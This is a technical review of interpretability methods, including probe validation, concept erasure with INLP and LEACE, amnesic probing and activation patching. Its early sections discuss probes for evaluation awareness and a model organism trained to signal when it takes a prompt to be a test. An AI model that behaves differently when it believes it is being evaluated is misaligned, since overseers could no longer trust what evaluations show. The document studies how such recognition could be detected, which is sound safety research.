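Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that detect harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from its training datasets but recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. To find out what the probes had learned, they replaced the harmful content of requests and kept the structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified most of these harmless versions as harmful. For AdvBench, accuracy on the harmless versions was 20.6%, and it rose to 96.0% after a paraphrase removed the original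 sentence pattern, which shows that the probe had mostly learned how people phrase such requests.

Transfer tests can also change the layer at which a property appears to be represented. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested a probe that identified which instruction a prompt contained, holding out each wording in turn. The probe generalised to new wordings at layers 24 and 32, but at earlier layers it was specific to the wordings it was trained on. An investigator who tested only those wordings could therefore have located the instruction's meaning too early in the model.

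Transfer tests for evaluation awareness have a further difficulty because the labels usually record where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test. They then checked whether probes built on the original model could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared.

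A direction computed from 16 matched pairs, taken from the same earlier work that Heidari and her co-authors followed, scored 0.477, 0.494 and 0.443 on three datasets, no better than chance. It scored 0.931 on the fourth, BBH, but every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes from Heidari's team, trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned tests, had a median score of 0.661. This does not rule out matched pairs, because the symbol mostly follows exam-style cues, and a direction for some other kind of recognition would fail to predict it.

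Adding the matched-pair direction to the activations did raise the share of HarmBench answers containing the symbol, from 5.0% to 40.8%. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without predicting when it will occur, so successful steering does not validate a probe.

A successful transfer test rules out cues that exist only in the training templates, but not cues that both datasets share, such as the first word of the prompt if the training and BBH prompts open the same way. A failed test is harder to interpret because the model may encode the same property differently in the new domain.

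### Baselines built on surface cues

Garg's floor, the score that a simple description of the input already reaches, can show whether a dataset contains usable cues. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a practical way to check this by comparing a probe for unsafe prompts with classifiers that see only single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, or the length of the prompt. The probe and the classifiers use the same split of training and held-out data, so their scores are comparable.

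This check casts doubt on a common dataset for evaluation awareness, 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that word counts alone separate the dataset's evaluation prompts from its deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Nayan and colleagues had trained a probe on the same questions, and its AUROC stayed at or above 0.98 after a language model reworded the prompts. They concluded that the representation does not depend on format. But rewording a question usually preserves its topic and much of its vocabulary, and either could account for a score that high.

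A high baseline doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues, so the investigator needs to test both on prompts where those cues mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a request calls for, and included 220 requests with deliberately deceptive wording. The probe got 60% of these fully right and a word-count classifier got 39%, so the probe had access to information beyond word counts. The evidence in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) is weaker. Its probe distinguishes rule-based from consequence-based moral framing, but two word-based classifiers also scored 100% on the original data. On a set without the original templates, the classifiers fell to 50% and 44%, while the probe scored 59%.

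Beating a baseline rules out only the cues available to that baseline. A stronger text classifier might still match the probe.

### Several prompts as a random sample

Even a probe built from carefully matched pairs depends on the investigator's wording. To measure how much the wording matters, Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe ordinary deployment, then combined them into 36 pairs of framings. For each pair, Noël placed both framings around the same task text and took the difference between their mean activations as a direction, as in the matched-pair probe above.

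Across ten small open models, directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Of the variation in the directions, 27% was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The common part is larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near 0. It could represent the concept of being tested, or just vocabulary that the framings share.

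The choice of framing could also reverse the apparent effect of model size. Noël scored each direction on four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and correlated the score with size. With one evaluation framing held fixed, changing the deployment framing moved the correlation from +0.94, which would suggest that larger models represent evaluation more strongly, to −0.82, which would suggest the opposite.

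Noël's remedy is to treat prompts as a random sample from all those an investigator could have written. The reliability of a comparison between models is then

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{k}V_{\text{framing}} + \frac{1}{n}V_{\text{item}} + \frac{1}{kn}V_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of framing pairs and $n$ the number of blocks of scored items. The term $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{framing}}$ measures how differently the models respond to different framings, $V_{\text{item}}$ does the same for items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. A value of 1 would mean that new prompts and items always rank the models in the same way. With one framing pair the value was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a conventional reliability of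 0.80 takes about nine framing pairs, if models really differ as much as published scores imply. These figures rest on four models from one family, and the values for two other families ranged up to 0.263, still far below 0.80.

A single pair of framings does not identify a unique direction for evaluation awareness, so an investigator should build directions from several pairs and report how much they agree. The location of the best layer is also uncertain. When Noël re-examined a published claim about its depth, resampling the scored items alone moved the best layer across 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% at most. The top-scoring layers had nearly equal scores, so the data supported only a range of layers.

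### Properties the model does not need

A probe can pass all of these checks and correctly read a property that the model does not need for its task. The classic demonstration is *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The networks were recurrent or simply summed word vectors; none were transformers. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe on one of the recurrent networks still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. The results for subject and object number were similar.

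Much of this information came from word embeddings already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training data. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have the capacity.

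Transformers also retain information they don't use. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček report in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* that probes can find the subject's grammatical number at every word of a sentence in BERT. When they intervened on the activations, they found that BERT uses the number only at the subject and at words that agree with it. None of the probing measures they examined could identify those words.

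## Deleting what the probe found

Even an accurate and carefully checked probe does not show whether the model needs the property it detects. BERT, for example, encodes the subject's number at many words where it does not use it. To test whether a model needs a property, researchers remove it from the activations and check whether the model can still do the task, as Lasri and colleagues did with grammatical number. The model presumably needed the property if it now fails, and did not if it does as well as before.

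Both conclusions depend on removing the property completely and leaving the rest of the activation intact. Researchers have had trouble doing either.

### Deleting one direction

A linear probe for a two-valued property scores an activation by its dot product with a weight vector. Let $w$ be that vector, scaled to length 1. The simplest way to remove what the probe reads is to subtract each activation's component along $w$:

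$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Afterwards $h' \cdot w = 0$ for every input, so the probe gives the same answer for every sentence. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h'$ during the run and measures the model's accuracy on the task. Researchers have commonly taken a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model depends on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in place. To check this, Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion. The test networks had four layers and included transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They learned tasks that require tracking something along a sequence. In the parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so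 far is odd. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are currently open.

In the transformer's first layer, the original probe for bracket depth was 100% accurate before the deletion, and so was a new probe trained afterwards. In Mamba's last layer, accuracy for parity was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% with a new probe afterwards. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. Bracket depth has more than two values, so its probe has several weight vectors, but accuracy recovered with a new probe even when Jiang deleted all of them.

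An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let $y$ be a property with the values 1 and −1, and suppose the model stores it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has $w = (1, 0)$, and deleting that direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers use. If they use the first, the model fails even though $y$ is still available, so the failure shows only that the model relied on that coordinate. If they use the second, the model succeeds, but that doesn't mean it could do without $y$.

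Jiang found both patterns. On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe did as well as the old one. On parity, and on a third task about combining permutations, the deletion reduced accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%. Taken at face value, those small losses would mean that the networks hardly used the parity information that probes read from them so well.

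A small drop in accuracy after deletion can also come from how researchers train probes. They often rescale every coordinate to the same variance first, then convert the probe's weights back by dividing each one by the coordinate's original standard deviation. This gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it changed accuracy by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

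Training a new probe after the deletion takes little time and shows whether the property is gone. If the new probe can still detect the property, the researcher has to remove more, or remove something else.

### Removing every linear trace

The older solution is to keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

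1. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix $W_0$ to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of $W_0$, which is the set of vectors $x$ with $W_0 x = 0$. This removes everything the classifier was using.
3. Train a new classifier $W_1$ on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Continue until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

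The result is a single projection matrix, $P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)} P_{N(W_0)}$, where $P_{N(W_i)}$ is the projection onto the nullspace of classifier $i$. Each round removes one direction for a two-valued property and up to $k$ directions for a property with $k$ labels.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word embeddings, where a linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier scored 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still scored 85.0%, so the embeddings still contained gender information that a linear classifier could not use.

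INLP can take many rounds because it removes whichever direction each classifier happens to use. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact condition that makes this search unnecessary. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess on a convex loss such as cross-entropy if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If those means are all the same, the classifier would then receive identical inputs and could do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can get a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

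Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (h - \mu)$$

$\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. The projection $P$ then picks out the part that correlates with the labels, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $h$.

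For a two-valued property, $P$ covers at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two class means, the formula becomes

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta$$

In the two-copy example, the class means are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so $\delta$ points along $(1, 1)$. Deleting the component along $\delta$ removes both copies and leaves the same vector for every input. So deleting one direction can be enough to linearly erase a two-valued property, provided it is the direction between the class means and not just any direction a probe can use.

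Mean projection is a simpler method that deletes the direction between class means without the whitening step. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the embedding space less (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022).

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the activations of BERT's last layer, passed the result to the part of the model that outputs a word, and counted how often that word was still correct. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to output, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal.

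The deletion experiments included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion may do damage. The second restored the correct label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the deletion also removed something else.

Removing information about where phrases begin raised the model's accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%, and removing information about where they end raised it to 94.3%. Yet a linear probe could identify phrase beginnings with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Removing information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered the model's accuracy to 83.1%, while random deletion lowered it only to 92.6%.

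Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and INLP deleted 738 directions for one property and 22 for another, so their effects are hard to compare. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they are a direct counterexample to the idea that a model uses whatever a probe can read. But the phrase boundary result applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier, and when they hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase ends did the most damage at layer 6.

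The effect of a removal also depended on the kind of word. Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy in predicting hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy for hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Without this information, BERT often replaced words such as "and" and "of" with verbs or nouns.

The largest drops in the study came from removing properties with many labels, and these drops are the least reliable. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions to remove grammatical roles (such as subject and object) leaves almost nothing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with INLP and then with more precise methods. In each cell of the table, the left number is BERT's accuracy after removing the property, and the right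 number is its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

| Property removed | INLP (Elazar and colleagues) | INLP (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | LEACE (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, 41 labels | 7.1% / 12.3% | 8.7% / 4.7% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 12.3% / 56.5% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
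| Part of speech, 12 labels | 61.9% / 89.7% | 73.0% / 90.2% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used INLP, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those experiments don't show whether BERT needs the properties. Removing a property with LEACE lowered performance by 4 to 23 points, while random deletion lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore does use all three properties, but most of the drop of more than 80 points that INLP caused for those two properties came from damage to other information. More thorough linear removal can't explain INLP's larger drops, because both methods brought a linear probe for the two properties to within about three and a half points of guessing the most common label. The property whose removal caused the largest drop also changed, from grammatical role in the original study to detailed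 part-of-speech labels with LEACE.

### Random subspaces of equal size

Jiang used INLP to repeat the tests in which deleting one direction had failed, and compared every result with that of deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. The loss in the next table is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that the deletion removed, $(\text{clean} - \text{ablated}) / (\text{clean} - \text{chance})$. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are small pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. The figures are averages over four training runs.

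| Model and task | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer transformer, parity | 96 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Four-layer transformer, brackets | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Four-layer transformer, brackets | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | up to 256 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | up to 256 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

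On parity, deleting the whole subspace reverses the conclusion. The networks that lost at most 4.9% when Jiang deleted one direction lost most of their accuracy when the whole subspace was deleted, while deleting random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The bracket results show why a loss is hard to interpret without the number of deleted directions and the matching random loss. The four-layer networks have only 128 dimensions, so deleting 100 of them at random destroys more than half of the transformer's performance. With 32 directions deleted, the random loss is still small and the difference is clear.

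The results for the pretrained models are less certain. INLP was supposed to continue until a new probe fell to chance, but it reached that point within its limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, where chance is 50%, a new probe still averaged 54% on Pythia and 64% on Mamba. The losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Jiang treats them as lower bounds on the losses that complete erasure would cause. That is right only if the deleted directions carried nothing else the model needed. Random subspaces cannot establish this, because they control only for the number of directions deleted. Supplying the correct label again, as Elazar and colleagues did, would help to check it.

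In one of the four-layer Mamba networks, removing only 23 directions with INLP lowered the parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, and the network still solved the task perfectly well. It therefore did not depend on linearly encoded parity at that layer. The other Mamba networks trained on the same task lost much more, and the group's average loss was 0.46, so two networks with the same design and training data may differ in whether they depend on a property at the same place.

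### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where deleting what it found does the most damage. Jiang compared the two in Pythia-160M, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, by deleting the probe's direction at each layer in turn. The probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%. Deletion did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered performance by 30.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where deletion lowered performance by less than a point, while the largest drop was 46.3 points at layer 19.

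These losses measure how sensitive the model is to a disturbance of one linear format. Because they come from deleting one direction, by Jiang's own argument they do not show at which layer the model needs bracket depth. The exact peak is also uncertain, since the standard deviation for Pythia's layer 7 was 19 points across four training runs. But the two peaks fell at different layers in all three pretrained models that Jiang examined on the bracket task, and Elazar and colleagues saw a similar gap with INLP. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could recover it accurately only towards the last layers.

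Sometimes there is no single most readable layer. On the bracket task, probes reached exactly 100% at two to four neighbouring layers in every four-layer design, so the software's tie-breaking determined which layer counted as best. For Mamba, the selected layer was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. If these results were averaged together, the variation would seem to come from differences between the trained networks, when it comes from measuring at different layers. Jiang's rule is to take the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best.

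Another mistake is to train the probe on one vector and delete the direction from another. For models like Pythia, a standard software library returns the residual stream after each layer, but the last vector it returns has already been through the final layer normalisation. An intervention on the last layer's output happens before that normalisation, so a researcher who trained the probe on the last returned vector would be deleting a direction from activations the probe was not trained on.

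### Taking a truth probe apart

Deleting a probe's direction can change a model's behaviour even if only part of that direction matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open chat model from Google. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Using the activations at layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

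To take the probe apart they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used each feature's alignment with the probe's weight vector, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The other used the gradient of the model's output, meaning how much a small change in $f_i$ would change the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

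They then deleted sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6% of answers and mostly changed the probe's score. Deleting random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that the deletions had broken it.

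The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Deleting more features could also flip fewer answers. Deleting 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but deleting all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

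Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Deleting the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, which depends on how active a feature is as well as its alignment, flipped 17.6%. Ranking features by alignment alone did badly because a feature can point in the same direction as the probe but rarely be active. The experiment therefore doesn't show that probes are useless for finding features that matter.

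Another problem with reading a probe's weights is that equally accurate probes can lead to different conclusions about which features represent truth. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe with different strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely between no regularisation and the strongest setting.

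The flips also don't show that the features implement deception. Of 90 answers that flipped when the researchers deleted 16 shared features, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model's answers did not become more accurate. The features seem to have the narrower role of pushing the model towards answering "True". The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary.

### Completeness and selectivity

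The examples so far show two ways for a removal to go wrong, by removing too little or too much. Erasure completeness is how fully an intervention removes or changes its target, and intervention selectivity is how far it leaves other properties alone. (Intervention selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity, which compares real labels with random ones.)

One objection to probe-based erasure is that it can't be selective. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, built a setting that made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended property. The probe still put some weight on other features, so deleting its direction would damage those as well. The problem is likely to be worse in ordinary text. If a probe for the subject's number has also picked up the number of the last noun, INLP will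 remove some of both. LEACE doesn't solve this, because it removes everything linearly correlated with the label in the data.

Erasure can also be incomplete, even when a method's guarantee is exact. LEACE equalises the class means over a whole dataset, but they may still differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a dataset of people in various professions, in which gender is undetectable overall but detectable among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even when the means are equal, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which depends on how the score ranks pairs of examples. Nonlinear traces are harder to remove. According to Jiang, earlier work on nonlinear erasure blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier, but another kind could still recover the property.

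Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both qualities for several methods. They trained separate validation probes on unmodified activations and applied them to the modified ones. For a removal, a perfect result is a validation probe that assigns equal probability to all $k$ values of the property. Completeness is then

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, \mathrm{TV}(\hat{P}, U)$$

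where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's prediction, $U$ is the uniform distribution and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 and "singular" 0.2, the distance is 0.3 and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. For an intervention that is meant to change singular to plural, the target is a probability of 1 for "plural", and completeness is 1 minus the distance from it. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the prediction for some other property, divided by the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero in spite of its perfect selectivity.

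The test was subject-verb agreement in BERT. The methods targeted the subject's number and were meant to leave alone the number of another noun just before the verb. The results below are for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable settings.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Reverses number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
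| FGSM | Reverses number, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries instead of deleting the directions they found. FGSM changes the activation by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe. Applying any of these methods more strongly eventually lowered selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable up to layer 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable from layer 10 on. Methods that remove a property were the least reliable at nearly every layer.

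A completeness of only 0.33 for INLP is surprising, since the method is designed to make a property undetectable. Nonlinear traces can't be the whole reason, because linear validation probes gave similar results. Canby and colleagues think that removing a property is itself the problem. Every English noun has grammatical number, so an activation with number deleted doesn't correspond to any possible sentence, and a probe trained on normal activations may respond to it in arbitrary ways. If they are right, the low scores are partly due to the validation probes and overstate how much of the property INLP leaves behind. But BERT's own later layers have never received such activations either, so a drop in accuracy after a removal could come from the unfamiliar input as well as from the missing property. Reversing the number avoids this problem, because "The key" and "The keys" are both normal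 inputs.

But a high reliability score doesn't make an intervention a good test of need. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, don't use a probe. They change the activation in whatever direction raises the logit of one verb form and lowers that of the other. On agreement sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method scored 0.87 for reliability, against 0.77 for AlterRep. Because they chose the direction for its effect on the verb, a change in the verb can't show whether the model was using the subject's number.

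### Why need is not location

Suppose an erasure passes every check: a new probe fails, other properties are intact, random deletions do no harm, and accuracy collapses. The model then needs the property at that layer and position, but the layer may have either computed the property or only passed it on. For example, an attention head in layer 3 might copy the subject's number to the position of the verb, and an MLP block in layer 9 might use it to choose "are". Erasing the number from the residual stream after any layer from 3 to 8 would ruin agreement equally, although layers 4 to 8 do nothing with it.

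Erasing the property at each layer in turn can show the range of layers over which the model depends on the stored value. The operations that write and use the value should be near the ends of that range, but only if the model holds a single copy. If other positions also hold the value, or if later components make up for the loss (self-repair), erasure may do no damage at a layer that normally supplies it. Elazar and colleagues saw information return in this way when they erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible. Probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

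Belrose and colleagues prevent later layers from restoring a deleted property in linear form by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. This tests more strictly whether the model needs the property at all. But because the procedure changes every layer, a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them.

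## Swapping activations between two runs

Erasing a property from the residual stream can't show which component computed it, and it can leave the model with activations that no sentence would produce. Activation patching reduces both problems. The researcher runs the model on two similar inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other, so the replacement is a vector the model computes for some input. The researcher can also copy the output of a single head or MLP block, so that the result points to a component and not just to a layer that information passes through.

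### One patch, step by step

The procedure below follows Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, with the agreement example in place of theirs.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the feature under study and have the same number of tokens. Here the clean input is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted input is "The key to the cabinet".
2. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
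3. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one, such as the output of one head at "cabinet". Later layers compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean output, then repeat for the other components.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

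$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is the score of one run, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the clean run scores 3 and the corrupted run scores −2 (all numbers here are invented). If patching one head raises the corrupted score to 2, the effect is (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8, so that head's output restores 80% of the difference. A head that raises the score only to −1 has an effect of 0.2, and one that lowers it to −3 has an effect of −0.2. The heads' effects need not add up to 1, because patching one head can change the outputs of later heads.

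### What to measure

The score in this example is a logit difference, the metric Heimersheim and Nanda trust most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of that stream, apart from the final normalisation. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore gets about the same score in any context. Probabilities are less stable, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

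Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of metric affects results, partly on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had given GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.03. A patch can't push a probability below zero, so no head could have an effect lower than −0.03, and their threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability, but they detected it when they used logit difference.

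The metric can also change which position looks important. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL and compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in the middle of it. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference.

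Logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look like a partial recovery. In the invented example, such a patch might make "are" and "is" equally likely. The score would then rise from −2 to 0, for an effect of 0.4, although the patch restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this. Another option is KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one, so it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

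### What to put in its place

Adding noise to the embeddings is convenient because it needs no second prompt. Researchers first used it to trace where models recall facts (covered in a later section). With this method, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 in GPT-2 XL. When they instead replaced the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum, the peak no longer stood out. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. On IOI, the two methods also identified different sets of heads under every metric tested.

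These differences don't prove that noise gives the wrong answer, and on some arithmetic tasks token replacement gave the sharper peak. But Zhang and Nanda have evidence that noise disrupts more than the intended information. In IOI, three heads called name movers copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and they normally give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second name keeps this pattern but swaps the names' roles, whereas noise splits the heads' attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention brought back the full logit difference after a name change (an effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

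The choice of words to corrupt also matters. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

Some of the peak for factual recall also came from patching several adjacent layers at once. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak in such a plot measures the effect of patching the whole window, and no single layer in it has to have a large effect.

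A researcher can also replace an activation with zero or an average instead of a value from a second input. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later components may rely on a head's average output, and because zeros gave noisy results. They used averages over sentences with three different names. Inserting an average removes only the information that varies across the averaged sentences, so an average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have contained the information that one name appears twice.

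Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Let a neuron's activation be $a(x)$ on one input and $a(x')$ on its counterpart, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

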